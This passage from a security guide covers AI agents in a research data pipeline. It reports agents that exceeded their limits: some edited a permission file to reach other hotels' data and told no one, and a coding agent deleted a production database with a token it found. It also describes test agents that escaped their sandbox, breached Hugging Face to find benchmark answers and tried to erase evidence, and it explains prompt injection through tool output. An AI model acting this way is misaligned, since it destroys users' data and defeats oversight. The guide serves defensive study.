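Their design removes the hotel number from the tool's parameters, so `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)` becomes `get_reservations(limit)`. The server reads the hotel number from a signed token that the agent can't alter, and a layer below the tool filters every query by that number.

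They tested the idea in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In some of the trials, the user gave an ordinary business reason for wanting another hotel's figures:

| Design | Trials | Agent obtained another hotel's data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool takes a hotel number, which the server checks | 41 | 26 |
| The same, plus an instruction to stay within one hotel | 33 | 0 |
| Tool takes no hotel number | 56 | 12, all by going around the tool |

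In the first design, the server granted all 26 requests that agents made for another hotel. In the other 15 trials, which used three versions of GPT-5.6, the agents declined to make such a request. Whether the 26 cases count as leaks is debatable, because the user had access to all three hotels and had asked for the comparison.

Trials with blatant injected instructions give clearer evidence that the first design depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed them in 27 of 36 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 18 of 36, while Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 versions never did. The team tested the standing instruction in the table's second row only with Claude and GPT-5.6, the models that had resisted the injections, so its apparent effectiveness there may be due to the models rather than the instruction.

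The 12 failures in the last row happened because the test version stored the permitted hotel in an ordinary file. Eleven Gemini agents and one GPT-5.4-mini agent used a shell to change that file or write a new one, and none of them told the user. The working system uses signed tokens, and its server rejected every forged or altered token the team sent. The researcher's agent also has a shell, and her settings file contains the database password. A restricted tool would add little protection while the agent could open that file and query the database directly.

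The study also found that row filters can distort results. In one heavily used table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel number, so every filtered query left them out. A filter that hides rows produces no error message. If some of the researcher's response rows lacked a study number, she could publish an average based on the rest without noticing. Her script should therefore check that it has received all 300 rows.

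The filter can also slow queries. On a large table, a query took about 5.8 seconds with the filter written one way and 0.1 seconds with it written another, because the slower version prevented the database from using its index. This would not matter for 300 rows.

### A deleted database at Railway

An agent can also destroy data without any attacker. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry reports that on 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The database was on a storage volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway.

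*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes an agent that ran into a credential problem during a routine task in a test environment. It searched for a Railway token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its action, but the deletion command itself is not in dispute.

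Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete data. He claims that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side. Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but this one covered Crane's entire account. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. These limits restrict where a token works rather than what it can do, so a token for the main project might still have been able to delete that project's volume.

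Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo deleting a volume, but its API deleted the volume immediately. The deletion also hid the volume's backups. Crane says that Railway kept them in the same volume and that his newest usable copy was three months old. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data. The company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, but he does not say whether the recovery used them. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it now also delays the deletion of backups.

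Customers can't count on such a recovery. In July 2026, the user denseflux (2026) complained in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* that Railway's own AI agent had erased a database. Railway's support bot replied that the company could not restore data after actions by a user, or by the agent on the user's behalf. Delaying volume deletion also doesn't help if an agent empties a table with an ordinary SQL command.

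The researcher needs a backup that her agent's credentials can't delete, such as a copy in another company's storage under a login that isn't on the laptop. She also needs to keep old copies, because she may not notice an alteration for weeks. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If an agent changed forty scores on 1 March and she noticed on 20 March, every daily backup would contain the wrong scores, but a weekly one would still have the right ones. If she didn't notice until June, Railway would already have deleted every scheduled backup made before the change.

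### What the database operator can still do

The researcher could give the agent a database role that can only read the responses and solutions and add rows to the score table. The agent then couldn't alter or delete an existing score, though it could still disclose the responses or add a false score. She could also put each study in a separate account, so a key to one doesn't open another.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
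|---|---|---|
| Row rules | Public-key users reading or changing other people's rows | Anything done with the secret key |
| Read-only role | The agent changing or deleting data | Disclosure of all it can read |
| Separate accounts | One study's key opening another study | Damage within the same study |
| Off-site backup | Permanent loss | Disclosure, and changes nobody notices |

None of these measures stops the database operator from reading the data, because the operator controls the software that enforces the rules. An intruder in the operator's systems may also be able to bypass them. Attackers can also get in through the operator's website. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P · supabase/supabase* describes a suspected flaw in Supabase's dashboard, which has a privileged connection to the customer's database. The flaw could have let an attacker run commands of their choice with that connection's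 rights. Anthropic found it by analysing the code and had not reproduced it.

### Encrypting data before it reaches the database

With client-side encryption, the researcher encrypts the data on her own machine and keeps the encryption key there, so the operator stores only encrypted text. Someone who steals the secret database key gets the same unreadable text, and so does an agent following a malicious instruction, unless it can also reach the encryption key.

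The main drawback is that the database can no longer search the data or calculate with it. Good encryption turns the same answer into different text each time, so the database can't find everyone who answered "B" or compute an average. She would have to download the rows and decrypt them first. If each response takes up 2 kilobytes, her 300 responses come to 600 kilobytes, which is a small download. A study with 50 million responses would need a 100-gigabyte download for each search.

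She could make the encrypted answers partly searchable again by storing a tag next to each one. The tag is a fingerprint computed from the answer and a second secret key, so equal answers get equal tags. To find everyone who answered "B", she computes the tag for "B" and searches the database for matching rows.

Matching tags reveal which participants gave the same answer. Suppose 210 people share one tag on a puzzle, 60 share another and 30 share a third. The operator knows that most people choose the tempting wrong answer, so it can guess that the 210 people with the most common tag gave that answer. Tags work better for values that rarely repeat, such as email addresses.

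Encryption also leaves some things visible, including the number of rows, their size and the time of each change. It doesn't stop the operator from deleting rows or restoring old ones. The operator could also swap two participants' encrypted answers, unless the researcher uses a form of encryption that ties each answer to its participant number. She also needs a backup of the key, because she can't recover the data without it. The notebook needs the key to score the responses, but giving it the key would let Google's machine read them.

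### Detecting altered results

A hash chain with an outside anchor can detect when someone restores an older signed score file or forges one with a stolen signing key, which signatures alone can't detect. This works only if the genuine result was in the chain before the last anchor.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and in practice nobody can find two different pieces with the same one. Let r₁, r₂, and so on be the results in the order in which she records them, and let H be the hash function. She starts with a fixed value h₀ and computes

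hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where ‖ means placing the two pieces of data end to end. Each hash depends on the result it accompanies and on every earlier result.

This isn't enough on its own, because an attacker who can write to the database can change a result and recompute all the hashes after it. She therefore also records the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't alter, such as in an email to a co-author or a paper notebook. This copy serves as the anchor.

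Suppose she has recorded 40 results by Tuesday evening and emails h₄₀ to her co-author. On Wednesday an attacker changes result 17 and recomputes h₁₇ to h₄₀. The hashes in the database are still consistent with each other, but the last one no longer matches the hash in the email. The same comparison would expose a missing result or an older version of the whole table.

An attacker can still change results recorded since the last anchor without being caught, so anchoring every night limits that period to a day. A mismatch doesn't show which result changed, and she would need a backup to find and restore it. The anchor also has to be outside the laptop's exposed set, because malware on the laptop could change hashes posted to a repository that the laptop can rewrite. If she makes the hashes public, she should include a long random value in each result, because otherwise someone could guess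 likely scores and check them against the hashes.

The chain also can't show who changed a result, and the database's log may point to the wrong person. In the trials by Baig and colleagues, some agents used a session file from another trial, and the log recorded their requests under that trial's name. The chain can't show that a result was correct when it was first recorded, either. If the scoring script drops forty participants before it records the first score, every hash will still match.

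## The remote notebook: Google Colab driven by an agent

Encryption and row rules protect the responses only until the scoring code reads them. In the example pipeline, that code runs on a Colab runtime, a virtual machine that Google starts at the researcher's request. Developers used to copy code from their terminals into Colab by hand, but in 2026 Google released two tools that let an agent on the laptop do it.

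### What runs on which machine

*Announcing the Colab MCP Server* (Mew, 2026) introduced the first tool, an MCP server, in March. This small program runs on the laptop and connects the agent to a Colab notebook open in the browser. The agent can then add, run and rearrange cells, and install packages. The published configuration contains no Google key because the researcher is already logged in to Google in that browser.

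In June, Google announced a command-line tool that any agent with a terminal can use. The tool can start a runtime, send code to it, fetch files and shut it down, according to its documentation, *Colab CLI*. By default it uses a Google Cloud login stored on the laptop, and it saves session tokens in a file in the user's home folder.

That login may give access to more than Colab. *Google's Low‑Key Launch*, a condensed blog post by Old Zhang's AI Learning, gives a login command that requests access to all of Google Cloud. Google Cloud warns that someone who steals a token from its command-line program can keep renewing it without the password or the second login step, and appears in the logs as the victim. This adds little risk if the researcher keeps nothing else on Google Cloud. If her department stores data there, logging in to rent a graphics processor leaves a credential on her laptop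 that may also give a thief access to that data.

### One fine-tuning job

Google's demonstration fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to write better database queries. It uses QLoRA, a method that compresses the model's original weights, leaves them unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapter consists of a d × r matrix B and an r × k matrix A, and the tuned model uses

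W + (α/r)BA

where α sets the adapter's strength. Old Zhang's AI Learning gives r = 16 and α = 32 for the demonstration. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 then needs 16 × (1,000 + 1,000) = 32,000 new numbers instead of a million, so the result is quick to download, and quick to steal.

Suppose the researcher's agent tunes her small model in the same way:

| Command | What goes to Google | What comes back |
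|---|---|---|
| `colab new --gpu T4` | Proof of her Google login | Access to a new runtime |
| `colab install` | Names of packages | Installation messages |
| `colab exec -f finetune.py` | The text of the script | Whatever the script prints |
| `colab log` | A request | The session's history, as a notebook |
| `colab download` | Names of files | The adapter, the tokenizer and their settings |
| `colab stop` | A request | Confirmation |

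The agent has to download the adapter before stopping the runtime, because Google deletes the runtime's disk along with the runtime. Google's list of commands leaves out the download, which is mentioned only after the list, so an agent that followed the list exactly would lose the adapter.

The tool reads the script on the laptop and sends its contents to Google, including the database password if the agent has written it there. The password may also return in the exported history. According to Old Zhang's AI Learning, the demonstration also passes the runtime a token for Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

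### How far the sandbox goes

Mew says that letting an agent run code directly on one's own hardware "may not be ideal" and offers Colab as a "fast, secure sandbox". Using Colab protects the laptop from much of the code that would otherwise run there. Google's FAQ, *Colaboratory*, describes each virtual machine as private to one account and says that Google deletes it after a period of inactivity. If the agent had installed the malicious LiteLLM release on a Colab runtime, the malware would have found no browser cookies or draft paper there.

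The agent itself stays on the laptop, usually with a shell and access to the settings file. It chooses where each command runs, so a prompt injection can make it run commands on the laptop instead of in Colab.

Code on the runtime can also reach the internet, so it can send out anything it can read. The sandbox therefore protects the researcher's data only if she keeps both the data and its keys outside, and Colab makes it easy to bring them in.

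Mounting Google Drive makes her stored files appear as a folder on the runtime. Google warns that this lets any code in the notebook access any file in her Drive, which includes code in packages she has never read. Google usually asks for her consent each time she connects to a new runtime. In some cases it asks only once and mounts the Drive automatically in later sessions, unless another user has edited the notebook.

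This consent step holds up an agent working alone. According to the instructions for a third-party Colab tool on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, a first attempt to mount Drive hangs for 600 seconds if nobody approves it. InfoQ's *Google Launches Colab CLI for Developers, Automation, and AI Agents* quotes a developer who hopes to avoid "the usual browser loop, because that kills agents fast". But the researcher has reason to want that loop, because it is her only chance to decide whether the code gets access to her whole Drive.

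The command `colab auth` similarly signs the runtime in to Google Cloud services, such as file storage and the BigQuery database. Colab gives more selective access to stored secrets. Thinktecture explains that all of an account's notebooks show the same list of secrets, but the owner decides which notebooks may use each one. Once the owner allows a notebook to use a secret, any code running in that notebook can request it.

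Deleting the runtime removes any malware on it but doesn't revoke a key that the malware has already sent out. The command-line tool runs a background process that keeps an idle runtime alive, so if the agent doesn't stop the runtime, it can last until Colab's time limit, which is generally 12 hours, or up to 24 on the Pro+ plan. `colab run` avoids this by shutting the runtime down when the script ends.

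### The exposed set of a runtime

Suppose a malicious package is running on the runtime. In the bare version, the researcher has uploaded the script and the 300 responses without names, and has supplied no credentials. The package finds these files and the new weights. Since there are no credentials to follow, the procedure ends with three of her seven assets exposed: the idea, the participant data and the weights.

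If she also wants to test a larger model from the notebook, she has to give the notebook her router key. The key and the router credit it can be used to spend bring the total to five assets.

With Drive mounted and no stored key, the starting set contains every file in her Drive, including the notebook with the token for her private model repository. The first round adds the weights of her previous project, and the second adds nothing.

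| Runtime | What it holds | What its credentials open | Assets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Script, responses, new weights | Nothing | 3 of 7 |
| With the router key | The bare set and one key | Router credit | 5 of 7 |
| With the full database key | The bare set and one key | Solutions and scores | 6 of 7 |
| With Drive mounted | The bare set and all Drive files | The private model repository | 4 of 7 |
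| With Drive mounted and the project folder backed up there | The bare set, all Drive files and the settings file | The repository, the database and router credit | 7 of 7 |

Mounting Drive looks less harmful than storing the router key only because the table lists just this experiment's assets. Her Drive may also hold her students' marks or another study's consent forms. Nothing limits what a thief can read from a mounted Drive the way a spending cap limits what they can do with a router key.

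The package can also write to Drive. It could change another notebook stored there, and the changed code would run the next time she runs that notebook, perhaps with access to a key that the first notebook was never allowed to use. Even on the bare runtime, the package can alter the weights and scores of the current job, so the runtime is part of her trusted computing base for those results unless she repeats the evaluation elsewhere.

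### What comes back to the laptop

The package can't open files on the laptop, but it can print text that the agent will read there. It might print "installation incomplete, run this command locally", followed by a command that downloads malware. If the agent obeys, the attacker gets the laptop's exposed set. A participant could try the same attack in a free-text answer if the script prints those answers. In both cases the separation between the two machines depends on how well the model resists prompt injection, though a sandbox is meant to hold even when the model fails.

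Some model files can run code without any help from the agent. An example in the tool's documentation downloads a file called `model.bin`. Files with this ending often use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading the file. Recent versions of PyTorch, the usual library for such files, block most of these instructions by default, but older versions don't. The prompt in Google's fine-tuning demonstration specifies the safetensors format, which stores numbers and a description of their layout and cannot run code. A model's settings files are plain text, but they can point to additional Python code, which the loading library runs if the user has set it to trust such code.

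A notebook's saved output can contain web pages with scripts. The US edition of Google's *Colaboratory* explains that Colab shows such output in frames from a separate web address, which keeps the scripts away from the rest of the page. A downloaded notebook loses this protection, so its safety depends on the program that opens it. Jupyter, the open-source software on which Colab is based, blocks scripts in notebooks it doesn't recognise until the user trusts them. If the agent runs the downloaded notebook on the laptop, the remote machine no longer isolates the laptop from the notebook's code.

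The researcher can limit what the runtime sends back to the agent. If she needs only 300 scores, a short program on the laptop can reject any file that contains anything besides 300 numbers between 0 and 1. This check blocks hidden instructions but not false scores. It also hides error messages from the agent, which makes the agent worse at fixing bugs. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read full output while it works with invented data, and only the checked numbers once the real responses are on the runtime.

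### An installer that names no version

The MCP server must be installed on the laptop before it can send code to Colab. Mew's configuration installs it with `uvx`, the same kind of download-and-run command that brought the March LiteLLM malware onto the FutureSearch developer's laptop. The command downloads the server from Google's code repository without specifying a version. A September copy of Google's instructions, *Colab-mcp*, still didn't specify one.

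Anyone who can change the main branch of Google's repository could choose what new users run on their own machines, outside the sandbox. Google presumably guards that repository better than a small company would. The researcher can remove most of the risk by adding the identifier of a specific commit (a saved state of the code) to the address, though the packages the server depends on may still change.

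The command-line tool is easier to pin to a known version because Google publishes numbered releases on PyPI, with file hashes and a signed record of who published them. Checking the signature would expose a copy from an impostor, but not a malicious release from Google's own pipeline.

### What Google can see and what it promises

Other customers cannot access a runtime that is private to one account, but Google operates the machine and could technically read its memory and disk. Google's additional terms for Colab (2024) contain no specific promise about this data. They refer users to Google's general terms and privacy policy, and make users responsible for any outside service they connect. If a notebook sends responses to a database company, for example, Google accepts no responsibility for that company's security.

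Google says it collects prompts, related code and output from Colab's built-in AI features, uses them to improve its products and models, and may show the prompts and output to human reviewers. It keeps this data for up to 18 months in a form that no longer identifies the user, so it can't fulfil deletion requests. This is a problem for researchers who have promised participants that they can withdraw. Google asks users not to include confidential or personal information.

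These rules cover only Colab's own AI; an outside agent sends its prompts to the router and the model host. But Colab's AI features are on by default for eligible users and suggest code as they type, so if a researcher opens the notebook to correct a line, some of her code may go to Colab's AI as well.

Google also sells Colab Enterprise, which lets administrators decide who may open a notebook, restrict the movement of data between Google services and the outside, and manage the keys that encrypt notebooks and runtimes, according to Google Cloud's *Colab Enterprise release notes*. A university that manages its own keys can cut off access to stored data, but this doesn't hide the data while code is running. Public internet access is also on by default, according to Google Cloud's *Runtimes and runtime templates*, so malicious code could still send data out unless an administrator changes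 this setting. Colab Enterprise doesn't support Drive mounting, which removes the widest exposure in the table.

### Running one's own notebook server

The researcher could run Jupyter on a department machine. Google would then see neither the responses nor the code, so a breach at Google would not expose them. But she would have to manage logins, updates and network access herself.

Many people who take on this role leave the server open. In *Koske malware*, a July 2025 discussion on Jupyter's forum, a user asked what a report on the malware had meant by "misconfigured" servers. The report's author answered that people had connected JupyterLab to the internet without a login or with easily guessed passwords. Dark Reading's *Jupyter Notebook Ripe for Cloud Credential Theft, Researchers Warn* gives the example of a lecturer who might deliberately expose a server so that students can run an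 algorithm, though accidental exposure is more common.

Security companies have used decoy servers to learn what attackers do to an open server. Dark Reading reports that an intruder got into one run by Cado Security Labs in 195 seconds. Gould (2025) describes a campaign, also caught on Cado's decoys, that used exposed notebooks to mine cryptocurrency. DZone recounts an attack in which a script encrypted the files on the server and then deleted itself. Mining would slow a researcher's experiments, and she would lose any encrypted data she hadn't backed up elsewhere. Decoys don't show how many real servers attackers have entered.

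#### The marimo flaw

Even a careful operator's notebook server can be exposed. On 8 April 2026 the maintainers of marimo, an open-source alternative to Jupyter, disclosed a flaw in its built-in terminal. According to their advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the server checked the user's login on other connections but not on the terminal's. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore run commands on it. Endor Labs notes that this worked even on servers whose owners had set an access token, and that marimo often runs with full administrator rights in its standard Docker images.

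Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports the first attack on the security company's decoys 9 hours and 41 minutes after the disclosure. The attacker checked that the flaw worked, came back to look around, and on the third visit took less than three minutes to copy a settings file with fake AWS keys and look for SSH keys. Sysdig says no public attack code existed at the time, but Endor Labs found a full demonstration in the advisory itself, which would make the attacker's speed less surprising. The advisory appeared at 22:50 London time and the attack began at 08:31 the next morning, so a researcher there who ran her own server would have had to install the update overnight.

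A month later, an attacker used the same flaw to reach a Postgres database. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, gives a chain that follows the exposed-set procedure closely:

1. The notebook server held two cloud credentials.
2. One of them opened a store of secrets at AWS, which contained an SSH key.
3. The SSH key opened a gateway server, where a file held the database password.
4. The password opened the database, and the attacker copied its contents.

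Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, although his own timeline runs to about 69 minutes. The work on the gateway and the database took less than two minutes. He concludes that an AI agent ran the later stages, partly because the commands included a planning note in Chinese and table names guessed without any hint from the server. He infers this from the style of the commands, but several clues fit an agent better than a prepared script. Either way, the attacker needed only credentials that someone had left accessible from the notebook.

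All these attacks began with a server that strangers could reach. If the researcher's server accepts connections only from the department's network, or only through an encrypted tunnel from her laptop, an outsider can't use a flaw like marimo's directly. Someone already on that network, or malware on her laptop, still could. She would also have to clean the server herself, because a department machine keeps its files and any malware from one job to the next, while Colab starts each new runtime from a clean copy.

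## A breached cloud host: Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, customers of Hugging Face, which stores models and datasets and runs small web applications called Spaces, had to rely on what the company found and decided to publish about a break-in. A researcher who runs her own notebook server can at least search it herself after a break-in.

The intruders were AI agents running two OpenAI models. During an OpenAI test of how well the models could exploit software flaws, the agents left the test environment and reached Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to the test, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, and had guessed that Hugging Face might store them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is only partly reassuring to anyone who keeps private test answers online,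 because the agents were looking for answers of that kind.

### From an uploaded dataset to the internal network

Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets on machines called workers. A worker opens files from strangers and also holds credentials for the company's own systems. The agents uploaded datasets that exploited this combination in two ways.

The first involved HDF5, a common file format for scientific data. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored elsewhere on the machine that reads it. Heber (2026), who directs the group that maintains the format, explains that the worker followed such references to its own private files and returned their contents through Hugging Face's API. Those contents included the worker's environment variables, which held secrets and tokens. The second flaw, in how the worker handled a dataset's configuration, let the agents run their own code.

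The worker was a confused deputy, like the agent in the Supabase demonstration. Heber stresses that HDF5 behaved as documented and ran no attacker code, so updating the library would not have helped, and Hugging Face had to change its own software. Heber advises services that accept such files to give the reading program as little file access as possible and to refuse outside references unless they need them. The same applies to a researcher whose agent opens a collaborator's HDF5 file on her laptop and then uploads what it loaded.

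The credentials on the worker gave access to Hugging Face's cloud account and to some of its clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, the agents gained administrator rights on several clusters in under 13 hours. A single credential that an internal service shared across clusters then gave them the same rights everywhere within a second. A stolen key also let them join the company's internal network. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* describes the shared credential as "scoped to everything instead of to one thing".

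cloudmagazin (2026) explains how a worker ends up with so much access. It may have to read from storage, write usage statistics and fetch software, and one set of credentials for all of this is easier to manage than several. cloudmagazin argues that the agents therefore needed no second flaw to move on. That was written before the full timeline came out, and the misconfigured internal service described by tl;dr sec suggests otherwise, but the keys on the worker clearly did much of the work. Krell, the security specialist who commented on LiteLLM, says in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that dataset pipelines get almost no security scrutiny.

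Customers could do nothing about this. Colab gives each account its own virtual machine, but a Hugging Face worker could open files from different customers on the same day, and a customer couldn't see whose files it had opened or which credentials were on it.

### About 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That averages one action every 22 seconds, although the agents did most of the work on a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Akamai puts the time inside Hugging Face's own systems at two and a half days.

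The count is a minimum because it includes only what the company could recover. The summary also refers to a single agent, while an outside investigation, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, refers to 700.

Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A human intruder could have found the same flaws and keys, but would probably have taken longer to try them all, giving the company more time to notice.

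### What Hugging Face said about the damage

The first public statement, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), came three days after the last recorded action. The company's account of the damage then changed as the investigation went on:

| Date | Customer data | Public files and software |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Still under review | No evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces; container images and published packages clean |
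| 27 July | Agents accessed five customer datasets, and read operational metadata tied to searches of the dataset server | No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages affected |

The names and contents of the five datasets suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, another set of security tasks.

Between those dates, some press reports made the first statement sound more reassuring than it was. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reported on 20 July that the company had not yet found evidence that the attacker had accessed customer data. cloudmagazin wrote that the company had confirmed user datasets were unaffected. But the notice had said only that the review of customer data was unfinished, and its "no evidence" statement was about tampering with public files. Customers who relied on these reports might have assumed too soon that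 their private datasets were safe.

The company also changed its technical explanation. On 16 July it described two ways of running code on the worker. By 27 July it described one of these as the HDF5 leak, which disclosed files but did not run code.

None of this suggests bad faith. A company that waits until it is certain before notifying customers leaves them with stolen keys that still work. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach considers the uncertainty of the first notice appropriate and warns against reading too much into findings of this kind. Even if the logs that investigators reviewed show no bulk copying, data may have left by a route the logs didn't cover.

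### Why customers depend on the host's investigation

The researcher can see the activity on her account, but only the host has the logs of its workers, clusters and internal network. If an intruder used the host's administrator rights to read her private dataset, her account page would probably show no sign of it, because nobody had used her account.

Hugging Face's own logs were not enough to reconstruct the attack. The company based much of its reconstruction on records that the agents had left on an outside machine, which it retrieved while stopping the attack and matched with its own logs. An intruder who kept no such records, or deleted them in time, would have left the company with less evidence. Swarm traces reports that the agents did try to remove evidence.

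Outsiders could check part of the account because the agents had stored their tools and stolen files in public places. The security company HiddenLayer found two public Hugging Face repositories that the agents had used for this. Its analysis, in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, covers 510 objects uploaded within about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. They included the private notes, full session record and error log of an AI agent from an earlier security evaluation. Any visitor could have downloaded these, so in a breach like this, "accessed" can mean that the files were open to the whole internet for a while.

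The repositories also contained credentials. A temporary AWS credential remained valid for roughly three to four hours after the agents posted it, and a database credential had no expiry date. A thief with no interest in ExploitGym could have taken either one, so the agents' narrow aim didn't limit the possible damage. HiddenLayer also found that the agents' tools went well beyond searching for test answers, and that some searched backup copies of disks. The agents had also changed a container image for a purpose that HiddenLayer couldn't determine. Hugging Face's finding that its images and packages were clean could still be right, since the agents may have changed an image that the company doesn't ship, but a customer can't check this from outside.

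On 21 September, the Swarm traces researchers told Hugging Face about public links that contained pieces of the agents' programs and some of the company's API keys. Hugging Face said that it already had copies of the programs but had not known about the links. It had revoked the keys in July, so they no longer worked. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials in its own investigation and, when it asked the company to revoke them on 20 July, learned that they were already invalid.

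### What a customer can do herself

Hugging Face advised its users to rotate their access tokens (replace each one and revoke the old one) and to review recent activity on their accounts. It did not say that the agents had stolen customers' tokens. The advice was a precaution that takes little effort to follow.

Suppose the researcher keeps her private model repository on Hugging Face and its token in her Colab notebook. She should replace the token and look for anything someone could have created with the old one. Hugging Face's *Stop Abusing Git for ML Data* explains that users can create storage access keys with a token, so she needs to find out whether replacing the token also disables those keys.

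When she reviews her account, she may find downloads at odd hours, a new token she doesn't recognise or a changed file. Such activity is good evidence of a problem, but finding none is weaker evidence that there was no problem, for the reason given above.

For changed files, she has a check that doesn't depend on the host at all:

1. Before uploading the weights, she computes their hash and emails it to her co-author, as she did with the chain of results.
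2. After the breach, she downloads the weights and computes the hash again, without loading the file into any program that could run code from it.
3. If the two hashes match, the file is the one she uploaded.

The emailed copy matters because someone with administrator rights at the host might be able to change both a file and the hash displayed beside it. If she sent the weights straight from Colab to Hugging Face without recording a hash, she may have nothing to compare them with once the runtime is gone.

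A matching hash doesn't show whether a file stayed private, because copying a file doesn't change it. If her private dataset had been one of the five, only Hugging Face could have told her, and she would then have had to tell her participants.

### Someone else's open sandbox

Hugging Face found the agents' records on an outside machine, where a cloud provider's customer had set up a public service for running and evaluating code. The agents gained full control of the machine and used it to send commands and collect what they stole. Willison names Modal as the provider, but the weak point was the service its customer had left open. OpenAI's technical report mentions other third parties whose publicly exposed credentials the agents used in the attack.

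The owners of the open notebook servers in the previous section mainly lost computing time and keys. Here the owner unknowingly helped an attack on somebody else. The company under attack sees traffic coming from the owner's machine, so she may have to explain herself to that company, her provider or her university. Her machine may also contain other people's stolen secrets and evidence that investigators need.

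A researcher could easily set up something similar. Suppose her next study asks participants to write short programs, and a web page runs each one on her machine to score it. She leaves out a login because the participants don't have accounts. Anyone who finds the page can then run their own code on her machine.

She could give each participant a single-use code and take the page down when data collection ends. The scoring machine should hold no credentials, start from a clean copy for every submission, and be unable to open connections to the internet. A stranger who got in could then waste some of her computing time but couldn't use the machine to attack anyone else. These precautions take perhaps an afternoon, and participants wouldn't notice them.

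### Investigating with a model on one's own machines

Hugging Face first noticed the attack through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It then tried to have AI agents go through the full log of more than 17,000 events, starting with leading commercial models through their APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

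The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Its agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Running the model in-house also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company during the analysis. The Dragos experiment showed that an intruder at a model host can read keys in prompts and try them within hours. A company that sends its incident logs to a commercial model would also be sending the keys in them, some of which the company might not have revoked yet.

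The earlier attempts may have undone part of this benefit. A provider has to receive a request before refusing it, so whatever was in the blocked requests had already left the company. Hugging Face doesn't say in its notice whether those requests contained credentials.

Hugging Face recommends having a capable model installed and tested before an incident. For a single researcher, a smaller model on a department server might be enough, since her logs would be far shorter, but she would have to test it first. Alternatively, she could remove the keys from the logs with a secrets filter and use her usual provider, although the provider's model might still refuse to analyze the attack commands. In either case, she should check the model's important findings against the original logs, because the attacker wrote much of the text in them and could have included a prompt injection.

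### The exposed set if the pipeline had stored its files there

Suppose the researcher had kept three things at Hugging Face in July: a private dataset with the 300 responses and the 200 puzzles with their solutions, the weights of her new model, and a Space that saves new results with a write token. A write token lets its holder read and change files.

Assume the worst case, in which the intruder can read every private file at the host. Hugging Face's findings don't suggest that this happened, and by its account a dataset about reasoning puzzles would probably have been left alone. But a different intruder might well want it. In the notation of the first section,

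H(host) = {responses, puzzles, solutions, weights, write token}

O(write token) = {all her repositories and stored files at Hugging Face}

The first round adds the weights of her previous project, if they weren't already in the starting set. Any storage keys created with the token would open only files already in the set, so the procedure stops there. Five of her seven assets are exposed: the idea (which the puzzles largely reveal), the participant data, the test answers, the weights and a key. The scores are in her database and the router credit is in another account, so neither is exposed, provided that the token can't spend money at Hugging Face.

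The token seems to add little, because the intruder could already read almost everything it gives access to. It would have mattered more if the intruder had reached only the machine running her Space, because it would have given access to the dataset and the weights until somebody revoked it.

An intruder with the token could also replace her weights with a file that runs code when she loads it, as some files from a Colab runtime can. That code could reach everything on her laptop. She could prevent this by checking the file's hash before loading it or by accepting only safetensors files.

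Stored files can contain credentials too. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports that his company, which makes a scanner for such leaks, searched every public dataset on the site. It found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets, an average of about 37 per affected dataset. Anyone could read these without breaking in. The scan didn't cover private datasets, whose owners may well be less careful because they expect nobody else to look. If the researcher had uploaded her agent's past conversations, including the one with the database password, the scores would be exposed too. If she had also uploaded a copy of the settings file, the router credit would be exposed as well, bringing the total to all seven assets.

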